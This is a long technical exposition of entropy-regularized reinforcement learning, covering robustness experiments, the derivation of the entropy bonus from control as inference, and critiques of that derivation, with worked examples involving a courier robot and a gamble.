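All the state-entropy policies in these tests also trained with some action entropy, because training was unstable without it. To separate the two, Ashlag and colleagues took a puck-pushing policy trained with both and continued training it for 2 million steps with state entropy alone. Its action entropy fell sharply, but it visited a similar spread of states and handled the blocks about as well as before. A policy that has learned to cover the table widely therefore does not need randomness in every action. It may still need some randomness to choose its route, since every test episode began from the same position.

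State entropy has its own weakness because it must be estimated from whole attempts. If the estimate uses a single attempt, a policy can get a high estimate by taking one long, winding path through as many states as possible, and may become deterministic. When Ashlag and colleagues used only a few attempts per estimate, state entropy could give less robustness than action entropy. Performance on the original task hardly changed, so a designer who tested only that task would miss the problem.

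### Keeping away from states with few safe options

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation of why entropy can help, based on safety. An agent is safe if it never enters a failure state, such as having fallen over. An action is *viable* if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. A safe policy can randomize only over viable actions, so its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of their number. An entropy bonus therefore makes states with few viable actions less attractive, and the agent tends to avoid them.

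Their first example is a grid with a cliff along part of the bottom edge. A fence stops the agent from stepping off, so next to the cliff it has three actions instead of four. This lowers the maximum entropy from 1.386 nats to 1.099, so the agent loses up to 0.288α in entropy bonus at each step it spends there. The agent also receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the right-hand column. As the temperature rises, the agent's most likely path moves farther from the cliff and takes longer. Massiani and colleagues computed these policies exactly, so the detour results from the objective and not from exploration.

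With the fence, the effect depends on plain entropy, since a penalty on divergence from a uniform reference does not favour states with more actions. Without the fence, every state has four actions and the two versions give the same result. The agent then keeps away from the edge because a large penalty for falling makes some actions there too dangerous to choose at random.

To test whether this distance from danger helps, Massiani and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on a pendulum and a hopper, with a penalty for failure in both tasks. The pendulum started upright and earned more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, an angle from which its motor was too weak to recover. After training, they made the policy always take its most likely action and added noise to that action. The table shows how often the agent avoided failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 episodes each.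 The larger noise level in each task is as big as the strongest action available.

| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Pendulum, noise up to 2 | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 0% | 35% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 83% | 48% |

This is the clearest evidence that entropy regularization can produce robust behaviour without randomness at deployment. During training, the policy learns to act well when its later actions are partly random, so its actions leave a margin for error. At deployment, outside noise replaces that randomness. For example, the pendulum stood closer to upright when its policy was trained at a higher temperature.

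Other kinds of training noise can have a similar effect. Massiani and colleagues cite a well-known textbook example, also with a cliff, in which an agent sometimes acts randomly while learning. An algorithm that accounts for these random actions when it estimates values learns a safer path, while one that ignores them learns a path along the edge.

The paper defines one policy as more robust than another if its total discounted entropy is at least as high from every state, and shows that robustness in this sense rises with temperature. It does not prove that entropy protects against action noise. The evidence for that comes from the experiments, and the hopper's results varied widely between training runs.

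An entropy-regularized policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty for failure makes sampling from it completely safe. A large enough penalty does make its most likely action safe. If the designer raises the temperature without raising the penalty, the entropy bonus eventually outweighs the penalty and the policy becomes less safe.

This kind of robustness came with lower returns, even without noise. Returns fell as the temperature rose, and at high temperatures the hopper moved more slowly. In some runs it learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. Massiani and colleagues also advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature during training if robustness matters. Lowering it avoids the loss in returns by bringing back the original problem, but also removes the incentive to keep a distance from danger.

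### Tasks that need precision

Avoiding states with few good actions is a mistake when the task requires going through them. Zhang and colleagues found this with the vehicle and the quadrotor mentioned earlier, where soft actor-critic did worse than proximal policy optimization. They didn't change the tasks after training, so their experiments show how much entropy can hurt performance but don't measure how much robustness it gives.

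The vehicle had to follow a curved track at high speed. Zhang and colleagues examined a moment when it was about to leave the track and compared two estimates of each action's value, both made from the same training data, one with future entropy included and one without. Without entropy, only a small range of actions looked good, those that braked and steered back. With entropy, actions that took the vehicle farther off the track looked better, because many actions there were about equally bad and the policy could randomize freely among them.

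Soft actor-critic's results on the quadrotor depended on how hard it was to control. The algorithm quickly learned to fly a simplified version, in which it set only the overall thrust and the forward tilt. When it had to set the speeds of all four rotors, it failed every time, while proximal policy optimization succeeded. The temperature in these tests was fixed at 0.2. Adjusting the temperature automatically improved soft actor-critic's results on some precision tasks, but it still didn't overtake proximal policy optimization. The automatic adjustment changes the temperature everywhere at once, whereas these tasks need little randomness at a few critical moments.

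The same distortion of values helped on other tasks. In one, a wall stood between the agent and the goal, and the agent could get around it in a single large step. Proximal policy optimization moved towards the wall because getting closer to the goal earned a reward, and then lost the randomness it needed to discover the way around. Soft actor-critic found the way around. In the hopper task, entropy led the policy to lean forward at a point in training when a more stable pose had a higher estimated value, and this risky move led to faster hopping later. These benefits came from exploration and did not require the final policy to be random.

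## How the entropy term follows from treating control as inference

The second argument for the entropy bonus uses *inference* instead of an adversary. Inference means reasoning from evidence back to its likely causes, as a doctor does when diagnosing a rash. In control as inference, the evidence is that every step of a delivery was "optimal", in a sense defined below. We assume this and calculate the probability that the robot took each action. These probabilities form a policy, and under the right assumptions it is the policy that maximizes expected reward plus entropy.

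### How control became an inference problem

In 1960, Kalman noticed that the equations for estimating a linear system's state from noisy measurements match those for steering the system at the lowest cost. For decades, this match was difficult to extend to nonlinear systems.

Kappen (2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, found a class of nonlinear problems with a similar property. The controller pays for steering and for passing through bad states. Kappen showed that the lowest expected cost it can achieve is

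J = −λ log E[ exp(−C/λ) ]

where C is the cost of the states along a path that the system follows without any steering, and the average covers all such random paths. The constant λ acts as a temperature. A planner can therefore estimate the best possible cost by simulating an unsteered system many times. The formula requires steering to be cheap in directions where the noise is strong and expensive where it is weak.

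Todorov (2008), in *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, found a counterpart for discrete-time problems. His agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence between its choice and the *passive dynamics*, the probabilities without control. If v is the lowest expected cost from a state, exp(−v) obeys the same equation as the probability of future measurements in a hidden Markov model, a standard model for inferring unseen states from noisy observations. Todorov concluded that only a restricted class of control problems has such a counterpart. According to *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), a 2012 paper by Theodorou and Todorov connected Todorov's problems with Kappen's. Lefebvre and Crevecoeur (2020), in *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization*,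 later derived similar algorithms from entropy-regularized control, without Kappen's restriction on noise and cost.

Treating control as inference does not by itself produce an entropy bonus. In 2003, Attias proposed fixing a start state, a goal state and the number of steps, then inferring the most probable actions in between. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that these actions do not maximize expected reward. They rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, treated each as the probability of a binary event, and searched for the policy that makes the event most likely. They proved that this policy maximizes ordinary discounted reward, and their algorithm can always choose a single best action in each state. In a 100-by-100 maze with unreliable movements, its policy agreed with those of two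 standard planning methods in all the states it was likely to visit.

The entropy bonus appears in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010), a paper on predicting an agent's actions from examples of its past behaviour. Many policies fit such examples equally well, so Ziebart et al. chose the one with the highest entropy, on the principle that it assumes the least beyond the data. That policy is a softmax over soft values. They also used a result by Grünwald and Dawid to prove that it has the smallest worst-case prediction loss. Eysenbach and Levine trace their reward theorem to the same result.

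Levine brought these strands together in his 2018 tutorial, and the derivation below follows his.

### The optimality variable

Levine adds an invented yes-or-no variable Oₜ to every step, called the *optimality variable*. Its probability of "yes" is

p(Oₜ = yes | sₜ, aₜ) = exp( r(sₜ, aₜ)/α )

A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward can be positive. Levine meets this condition by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward. The courier robot's rewards of 2 and 1 become 0 and −1. At α = 1, the left corridor is optimal with probability 1 and the right with probability exp(−1) ≈ 0.368.

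In *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory*, Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023) interpret optimality more concretely. At each step the agent may drop out of the task permanently, and the risk is higher when the reward is lower. "Every step was optimal" then means that the agent survived to the end.

Suppose 1,000 robots choose their corridors by coin toss. About 500 go left, and all of them survive. Of the 500 that go right, about 184 survive. The share of survivors that went left is

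500/(500 + 184) = 0.731

which is the softmax probability from the entropy-regularized objective. This is Bayes' rule, with the coin toss as the *prior* (the probabilities before we see the evidence) and 0.731 as the *posterior* (the probability afterwards).

For longer tasks, Levine uses a *graphical model*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each state and action have arrows to the next state and to the optimality variable for that step. Let τ be a *trajectory*, meaning a full sequence of states and actions, and let O stand for "yes" at every step. If the prior is uniform over actions, then

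p(τ|O) ∝ p(s₁) Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) exp( r(sₜ, aₜ) )

= [ p(s₁) Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) ] exp( Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) )

The bracket is the probability of the chance events along the trajectory, and the last factor is the exponential of the trajectory's total reward. The exponential is convenient because it turns the sum of rewards over steps into a product, which is also how probabilities combine over steps.

With deterministic dynamics and a known starting state, the bracket is 1 for every possible trajectory, so only total reward matters. Suppose the robot chooses a corridor and then one of two ramps. The left corridor has a reward of 0, and both its ramps have −2. The right corridor has −1, and its ramps have 0 and −3.

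| Route | Total reward | Exponential | Probability given optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, first ramp | −2 | 0.135 | 0.206 |
| Left, second ramp | −2 | 0.135 | 0.206 |
| Right, first ramp | −1 | 0.368 | 0.560 |
| Right, second ramp | −4 | 0.018 | 0.028 |

The exponentials sum to 0.657, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. The robot goes right with probability 0.588 and left with probability 0.412. The most probable route is also the one with the highest reward, so always choosing that route would be ordinary reward maximization, with no randomness.

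### Backward messages and soft values

Listing every route soon becomes impossible, because the number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the task. The standard shortcut is to work backwards from the last step and store one number for each state and one for each action in it. These numbers are called *messages*:

- β(s, a) is the probability that this step and all later ones are optimal, given that the agent takes action a in state s.
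- β(s) is the same probability given only the state, with actions drawn from the prior p(a|s).

At the last step, β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)). At every step, averaging over actions gives the message for the state:

β(s) = Σₐ p(a|s) β(s, a)

At earlier steps, this step must be optimal and so must all the later ones:

β(s, a) = exp( r(s, a) ) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) β(s′)

Bayes' rule then gives the policy:

π(a|s) = p(a|s) β(s, a)/β(s)

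In the example, β is 0.135 at the top of the left corridor and (1 + 0.050)/2 = 0.525 at the top of the right one. At the junction, β is 1 × 0.135 = 0.135 for going left and 0.368 × 0.525 = 0.193 for going right. The value for going right is 58.8% of the sum of the two, which matches the table.

Now take logarithms, writing Q(s, a) for log β(s, a) and V(s) for log β(s). If the dynamics are deterministic, the recursion becomes

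Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ p(a|s) exp( Q(s, a) )

The second line is the soft value for a divergence penalty, with the prior as the reference policy. So a soft value is the logarithm of the probability that an agent survives if it picks its actions from the prior. For the robot's original choice between two corridors, V is log 0.684 = −0.380. Adding back the 2 we subtracted gives 1.620, the same as the robot's guarantee in the divergence version of the reward game.

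Levine leaves out the constant factor p(a|s) = 1/n. Omitting this factor raises V by log n at each step and gives the entropy version, 2.313. He also notes that a non-uniform prior adds no generality, because adding log p(a|s) to the reward has the same effect.

### Where the entropy comes from

The messages produce a policy without any mention of entropy. To find out what this policy maximizes, we can measure how far the trajectories of an arbitrary policy π are from the distribution we want. Let q(τ) be the probability of a trajectory under π, and let Z be the constant that makes the target probabilities sum to 1:

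q(τ) = p(s₁) Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ|sₜ)

p(τ|O) = (1/Z) p(s₁) Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) exp( r(sₜ, aₜ) )

The KL divergence between them is

D(q‖p) = E_q[ log q(τ) − log p(τ|O) ]

Writing out both logarithms gives

D(q‖p) = E_q[ log p(s₁) + Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) − log p(s₁) − Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] + log Z

The terms for the first state and the dynamics cancel:

D(q‖p) = log Z − E_q[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

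The average of −log π(a|s) over the actions in a state is the policy's entropy there, so

D(q‖p) = log Z − E_q[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Because Z does not depend on the policy, minimizing the divergence means maximizing expected reward plus entropy. With deterministic dynamics, the policy computed from the messages reproduces the target exactly, so the divergence is zero and this sum equals log Z. In the example with ramps, the expected reward of −1.496 and the entropy of 1.075 add up to −0.420, or log 0.657, up to rounding.

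The reward comes from the log p term of the divergence, and the entropy comes from the −log q term. Without −log q, the best policy would put all its probability on the most probable trajectory under p, which here is the one with the highest reward. The entropy term arises because the goal is to match a whole distribution of trajectories, including those with lower reward.

The term inside the sum, r − log π, is also the worst-case reward that Eysenbach and Levine's adversary chooses. Learning algorithms can use it directly. For example, in a standard method that adjusts a policy's parameters by trial and error, Levine subtracts the log of each action's probability from its reward to add the entropy bonus.

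### Conditioning on good luck

When the dynamics are random, assuming that every step was optimal changes the probabilities of chance events as well as of actions. Consider again the choice between a safe payoff of 1 and a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The messages at α = 1 are

β(safe) = exp(1) = 2.718

β(gamble) = 0.9 × exp(0) + 0.1 × exp(4) = 6.360

The gamble's value is log 6.360 = 1.850, although its mean payoff is 0.4. The agent gambles with probability 6.360/(6.360 + 2.718) = 0.70. Subtracting 4 from every payoff to avoid positive rewards would divide both messages by the same number and leave the policy unchanged.

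The gamble looks good because surviving gamblers are mostly winners. By Bayes' rule, the probability of having won, given that the agent gambled and survived, is

0.1 × exp(4)/6.360 = 0.86

An agent that follows this policy therefore acts as if it would win 86% of the time, when its real chance is 10%. In general, exact conditioning replaces the true dynamics with

p(s′|s, a, O) = p(s′|s, a) exp( V(s′) ) / E[ exp( V(s′) ) ]

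which shifts probability towards valuable next states. The value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log E[ exp( V(s′)/α ) ]

as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes it for a general temperature. This is a soft maximum over outcomes, so a single very good outcome can dominate it. If losing the gamble cost 1,000 instead of nothing, its value at α = 1 would fall only from 1.850 to 1.697, and the agent would still gamble two thirds of the time.

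*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the agent as assuming that the next state will "conspire" to bring about good results. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, call this problem *optimistic inference* and list it as a known difficulty of planning by inference. According to Ziebart and colleagues, the problem arises because ordinary conditioning ignores the order of events. An agent learns how a chance event turned out only after it has acted, so the outcome cannot influence the action.

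The value of 1.850 would be correct for an agent like Todorov's, which can change the dynamics but is penalized for doing so. Suppose the agent can rig the gamble but loses one unit of reward per nat of divergence from the true odds. Its best choice is to raise the chance of winning from 10% to 86%, which gives an expected payoff of 3.434 minus a penalty of 1.584, or 1.850. The adversary that brought the gamble's value down to 0.103 is also penalized for changing the dynamics, and does the same calculation with the opposite sign. Arriojas and colleagues accordingly distinguish an *unconstrained* problem, in which the agent controls both its policy and the dynamics, from a *constrained* one, in which it controls only its policy. The courier robot faces the constrained problem because it can't choose how slippery the floor is.

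### Fixing the dynamics

Levine repairs the derivation with *variational inference*, which approximates a distribution by the closest member, in KL divergence, of a restricted family. His family contains only trajectory distributions that keep the true dynamics:

q(τ) = p(s₁) Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ|sₜ)

Only the policy π can vary. This q is the same one as in the expansion of the KL divergence above, which did not assume deterministic dynamics, so the expansion still holds. The member of the family closest to the target is again the one whose policy has the highest expected reward plus entropy. With random dynamics, however, the divergence usually cannot reach zero, because the target contains the optimistic dynamics and no member of the family does.

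The same result can be written as a lower bound. Z is the sum over trajectories of the target before normalization, p̃(τ) = Z p(τ|O). Multiplying and dividing by q(τ) turns this sum into an average under q, and Jensen's inequality gives

log Z = log E_q[ p̃(τ)/q(τ) ] ≥ E_q[ log p̃(τ) − log q(τ) ] = E_q[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Up to a constant, log Z is the log probability that every step is optimal when actions come from the prior. Statisticians call this the *evidence* and the right-hand side the *evidence lower bound*. The gap between them is D(q‖p). In the gamble, log Z is 2.206 and the best policy in the family scores 1.437, which leaves a gap of about 0.77.

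The lower bound is the entropy-regularized objective, so the best policy again comes from working backwards with Q in place of the immediate reward. Researchers call the resulting recursion the *soft Bellman equations*:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a)/α )

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α )

This recursion differs from exact conditioning only in that it averages V over next states instead of taking the soft maximum. Ziebart and colleagues had derived the same recursion in 2010 by maximizing the entropy of actions given only what the agent knows when it acts. For the gamble, Q is again the mean, 0.4, so the agent picks it with probability exp(0.4)/(exp(0.4) + exp(1)) = 0.35.

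The two methods differ most at low temperatures.

| α | Gamble's value under exact conditioning | Probability of gambling, exact conditioning | Probability of gambling, fixed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.770 | 1.000 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 2.850 | 0.976 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 1.850 | 0.701 | 0.354 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.499 | 0.426 |
| 10 | 0.480 | 0.487 | 0.485 |

With fixed dynamics, lowering the temperature recovers ordinary reward maximization, which always takes the safe payoff. Under exact conditioning, lowering the temperature makes the agent value the gamble at its best possible outcome, 4, and always take it. Raising the temperature removes this optimism but makes the policy choose between the two options with equal probability, so no temperature gives the right choice.

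Levine also introduces the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, by assuming that the task ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. The agent earns nothing after that. With fixed dynamics, this multiplies E[V(s′)] by γ. Under exact conditioning, the agent would act as if it could also influence when the task ends.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) notes that exact conditioning applies Bayes' rule, while the variational version, which fixes the dynamics, is a regularized control problem that still needs an optimization method, such as working backwards or improving the policy step by step. Levine restricts the problem to the true dynamics because a real agent cannot choose how random transitions turn out, not because probability theory requires it.

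### Two kinds of entropy

The entropy of the actions and the optimism about chance both come from the −log q term, but they can be separated. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows that the common kinds of inference all maximize the same expected log probability plus an entropy term, and differ only in what that term includes. Exact conditioning includes the entropy of actions and the entropy of next states, while finding the single most probable trajectory includes neither. The paper's *planning inference* includes only the entropy of next states, so the agent has no incentive to randomize its actions.

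The gamble at α = 1 shows the effect of each choice. Each cell gives the value of the whole decision and how often the agent gambles.

| | Dynamics free to change | Dynamics fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy counted | 2.206, gambles 70% of the time | 1.437, gambles 35% of the time |
| Action entropy not counted | 1.850, always gambles | 1, never gambles |

Exact conditioning is at the top left, and Levine's repaired version is at the top right. Ordinary reward maximization is at the bottom right. Planning inference at α = 1 is at the bottom left, and its agent doesn't randomize but still seeks risk. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues remove this risk-seeking by letting the temperature go to infinity, which lowers the gamble's value to its mean. This works because their objective has no action entropy term, which would otherwise outweigh the reward.

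They also tested how much the kind of inference matters, using 5,000 small, randomly generated decision problems with a reward only at the end. When the dynamics were nearly deterministic, finding the most probable trajectory led to good choices of the next action. When the dynamics were very random, approximate planning inference led to better choices than every other kind of inference they tried, including those they computed exactly.

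*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) avoids the optimism differently, by inferring a whole deterministic policy instead of a trajectory. The log probability of each policy is its expected total reward, up to a constant. Rewards are therefore averaged over chance events before the exponential is taken, and the gamble gets a probability of 0.35 with no restriction on the dynamics. For a single decision, this method always agrees with entropy regularization.

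In longer tasks, the two can differ widely. In one of Tolpin's examples, the agent can end the task with a reward of 1, or wait for no reward. After waiting, it returns to the same choice with some probability, and otherwise the task ends. There are two deterministic policies, with total rewards of 1 and 0, so Tolpin's method waits with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27, whatever the chance of returning. The entropy-regularized agent collects a new bonus each time it faces the choice. If the chance of returning is 0.9, the soft Bellman equation is

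V = log( exp(0.9V) + exp(1) )

The solution is V = 2.506, and the agent waits with probability exp(−0.1V) = 0.78. Tolpin's agent is uncertain about which fixed policy to follow, whereas the entropy-regularized agent makes a new random choice on every visit and gains from more visits.

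## Which assumptions the inference derivation needs

The inference derivation depends on five choices: an exponential link between reward and optimality, a uniform prior over actions, a temperature, a direction for the KL divergence, and dynamics that the policy cannot change. These choices would justify the entropy bonus if they all followed from probability theory or the decision problem, but if researchers chose them because they lead to a known objective, the derivation only restates that objective in probabilistic terms.

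### The exponential link

Levine concedes that setting the probability of optimality to exp(r/α) may look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice", but defends it on the grounds that it leads to a natural posterior. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, repeat the phrase but attribute the choice's popularity to mathematical convenience.

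A better argument for the exponential link is that probabilities multiply over steps in Levine's model, while rewards add. Suppose we want any two routes with the same total reward to be equally probable when the dynamics are deterministic. The link f must then make f(r₁) f(r₂) depend only on r₁ + r₂, and the only continuous positive functions that do this are exponentials. A linear link fails because rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a product of 0.25, while rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.09, even though both pairs sum to 1.

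This argument requires an optimality variable at every step, but Toussaint and Storkey use only one for the whole task. Their task stops at time T with probability (1 − γ)γᵀ, and the rescaled reward at that time is the probability of success. The overall probability of success is therefore (1 − γ) times the expected discounted reward, so maximizing it gives the ordinary optimal policy.

The link between reward and success probability explains only part of the difference. If we rescale the courier robot's rewards of 2 and 1 to success probabilities of 1 and 0.5, a robot that goes left with probability p succeeds with probability (1 + p)/2, which is highest at p = 1. But if the robot chooses by tossing a fair coin and we condition on success, the probability that it went left is 2/3. The same linear link therefore gives a deterministic policy when we maximize the probability of success, and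 a random one when we condition the coin-tossing robot's choice on success.

Repeating the second calculation leads to the answer of the first. If the robot adopts the posterior as its new policy and we condition on success again, the odds of left to right go from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1, reaching 1,024:1 after ten rounds. (Toussaint and Storkey use a faster update that moves to the best action in one step.) With the exponential link at α = 1, each round multiplies the odds by e instead of 2, so n rounds give the softmax policy at α = 1/n. The policy stays random only because the derivation updates a uniform prior just once.

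Levine also points out that the optimality variables are unnecessary. Multiplying each trajectory's weight by exp(r) directly leads to the same policy, and rewards no longer need to be negative because exp(r) need not be a probability.

### The prior and the temperature

The reward can absorb any other prior, as Levine notes, but that doesn't explain why the prior should be uniform. If the courier robot's prior puts probability 0.1 on the left corridor, conditioning on optimality at α = 1 raises that probability to 0.232, compared with 0.731 under a uniform prior. A deterministic prior gives a deterministic posterior. Only a uniform prior turns the penalty for deviating from the prior into an entropy bonus, and which prior is uniform depends on how the designer lists the actions.

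The temperature has a similar status. The inferred policy depends on the scale of the rewards, so the rewards must also encode how fast the probability of optimality falls as reward falls. An ordinary decision problem doesn't contain that information. Absorbing the temperature into the reward leaves the same choice to whoever sets the reward scale.

A bad choice can do more than add noise to a good policy. Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *VIREL*, give an example in which even the most probable action is wrong. In a warehouse version, the robot can make a delivery worth 1 or enter an empty hall with k exits, all worth nothing. Without discounting, the entropy-regularized policy enters the hall with probability

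k / (k + exp(1/α))

At α = 1, the robot is more likely to enter the hall than make the delivery once the hall has three exits, and with 100 exits it enters the hall 97% of the time. Making the trained policy deterministic, as many papers do for evaluation, would then send the robot into the hall every time. With 100 exits, the robot is more likely to make the delivery only if the temperature is below 1/log 100, or about 0.22.

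The example works only because the hall offers more actions than other states. If we keep the factor of 1/n that Levine drops from his messages, the hall has a soft value of 0 and the robot makes the delivery 73% of the time, whatever k is.

Keeping the factor doesn't help when only a few of the later actions are good. Suppose the left corridor leads to ten ramps, one worth 1 and the rest worth nothing, and the right corridor gives a certain reward of 0.5. The robot knows which ramp is good, so it should go left. At α = 1 it goes right 58% of the time, because the soft value of the left corridor is calculated as if the robot will often take a bad ramp.

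### The direction of the divergence

Levine minimizes D(q‖p), where q is the distribution of trajectories under the policy and p is the target. Several other methods minimize D(p‖q). Levine illustrates the difference with an action that can be any number, where −1 and +1 earn high rewards and 0 earns a low one. If the policy can have only one peak, minimizing D(p‖q) centres the policy on 0 because it has to cover both good actions, while minimizing D(q‖p) centres it near one of them.

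When the policy can match the target exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same policy. With random dynamics it usually can't, and the direction of the divergence then affects the resulting policy, even in the earlier choice between a safe payoff of 1 and a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.1. Suppose we hold the dynamics fixed, as Levine does, but minimize D(p‖q) at α = 1. The only part of the divergence that depends on the policy is −Σₐ p(a|O) log π(a), which is smallest when π(a) = p(a|O). The agent therefore matches the action frequencies conditional on O, which give extra weight to lucky outcomes, and gambles 70% of the time, as it did under exact conditioning. With D(q‖p) it gambles 35% of the time. Fixing the dynamics removes the optimism about chance only when we also minimize D(q‖p).

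### Why maximize a lower bound?

Eysenbach and Levine object to the use of a bound at all. If the goal were to make every step as likely as possible to be optimal, the agent would maximize

log E_π[ exp( Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

This is approximately expected reward plus half the variance of the reward (the paper's formula omits the half), so it favours risky policies. Researchers avoid the problem by maximizing a lower bound instead, but according to the paper, "artificially constraining algorithms to maximize a lower bound" suggests that the likelihood was not the real aim.

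The gamble example supports them. Statisticians normally use a lower bound because the evidence is too hard to compute, and they prefer tighter bounds. In the gamble, the evidence is easy to compute, at 2.206, and the bound with fixed dynamics reaches only 1.437. Letting the approximation change the dynamics closes this gap completely but produces a worse policy, so getting the sensible policy here depends on leaving the gap open.

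A lower bound doesn't have to contain entropy either. Applying Jensen's inequality to the expression above gives just the expected reward, E_π[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)]. Levine's bound has an entropy term because it applies to a different quantity, the probability of optimality when actions come from the uniform prior. In his derivation, the policy approximates the posterior rather than generating the actions.

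Levine co-wrote the objection, and the nearest thing to a reply from him is in his tutorial from the year before. The tutorial fixes the dynamics because real agents can't influence them. He calls this "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" as a departure from graphical models, then defends it as variational inference, where restricting the approximating family is routine. The defence gives a good reason to prefer the resulting policy, but that reason relies on a standard we had before doing any inference, namely what makes a policy good when the agent can't control the dynamics.

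### An entropy term that fades

Fellows and colleagues designed VIREL to keep the inference machinery and still end with a deterministic policy. VIREL's policy is a softmax over estimated action values, but its temperature is the *Bellman error*, which measures how far the estimates are from satisfying the equation that true values satisfy:

ε = (c/2) ‖ TQ − Q ‖²

Here Q is the current estimate, TQ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows under Q, and c is a positive constant. When the error reaches zero, the softmax becomes a plain maximum, and Fellows and colleagues prove that the estimates then equal the true optimal values. The proof assumes, among other things, that the estimator can represent those values and that they have a single maximum.

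For the courier robot with c = 1, estimates of 1.1 and 1 give a temperature of 0.405, and the robot goes left with probability 0.561. Estimates of 1.5 and 1 give a temperature of 0.125 and a probability of 0.982. With the correct estimates of 2 and 1, the temperature is zero and the robot always goes left. VIREL's values also leave out future entropy, so a hall with many exits gains no extra value.

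In simulated locomotion with five training runs per method, two algorithms based on VIREL matched soft actor-critic on easy tasks and clearly beat it on a humanoid and a four-legged robot. But the experiments provide little evidence about fading entropy. One algorithm kept a constant weight on entropy when it updated the policy and differed from soft actor-critic mainly in leaving future entropy out of its value estimates. The other used the Bellman error as its temperature, but performed poorly until Fellows and colleagues multiplied the error by a factor based on the average reward. The results fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that future entropy can distort values on difficult control tasks.

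VIREL uses one temperature for the whole problem. This temperature makes the agent more random when its estimates are poor, but doesn't direct it towards the actions whose estimates are least certain.

### A posterior that ignores what the agent knows

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) discuss that omission in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*. A posterior should describe what an agent ought to believe given its evidence. They argue that the inferred policy, although researchers call it a posterior over optimal actions, is not closely related to the probability that each action is best given what the agent has observed.

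Their test problem has N actions and a single decision per episode. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 in every episode or −2 in every episode, and the agent initially considers the two cases equally likely. The remaining actions all give 0.999. The agent's *regret* is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew action 2's reward from the start, and *Bayesian regret* averages this over the two cases.

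The best method is to try action 2 in the first episode. If it pays 2, the agent keeps choosing it and has no regret. If it pays −2, the agent has a regret of 3 from that episode and then switches to action 1. The average regret is 1.5, and trying action 2 is worthwhile whenever there are more than three episodes.

*Thompson sampling* is a much older method. In each episode the agent draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and acts optimally for that world, so here it tries action 2 with probability ½ until it has learned the truth. If action 2 is good, the agent wastes one episode on average before trying it, for a regret of 1. If action 2 is bad, the agent eventually tries it once, for a regret of 3, so the average regret over the two cases is 2.

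*Soft Q-learning* learns action values from the soft Bellman equations and follows the softmax policy. It values action 2 at its average payoff of 0, which is lower than the value of every other action. With 100 actions and α = 1, it picks action 2 with probability 0.0037 and picks one of the actions that pay 0.999, none of which can be the best, with probability 0.986. The correct posterior gives probability ½ each to actions 1 and 2.

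| Method, with 100 actions | Chance of trying action 2 in the first episode | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.5 | 2 |
| K-learning | 0.92 | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning, very high temperature | 0.01 | 51 |
| Soft Q-learning, α = 1 | 0.0037 | 136 |

The soft Q-learning figures assume that the agent acts perfectly once it has tried action 2. This favors soft Q-learning, because an agent with a fixed temperature would keep choosing at random. O'Donoghue and colleagues say that soft Q-learning's regret grows linearly with N at the best temperature and typically exponentially otherwise. By the softmax formula, the expected wait for the agent to try action 2 is about 1 + (N − 1) exp(1/α) episodes, which is linear in N at any fixed temperature and exponential in 1/α. At α = 0.1 and N = 100, it is about 2.2 million episodes.

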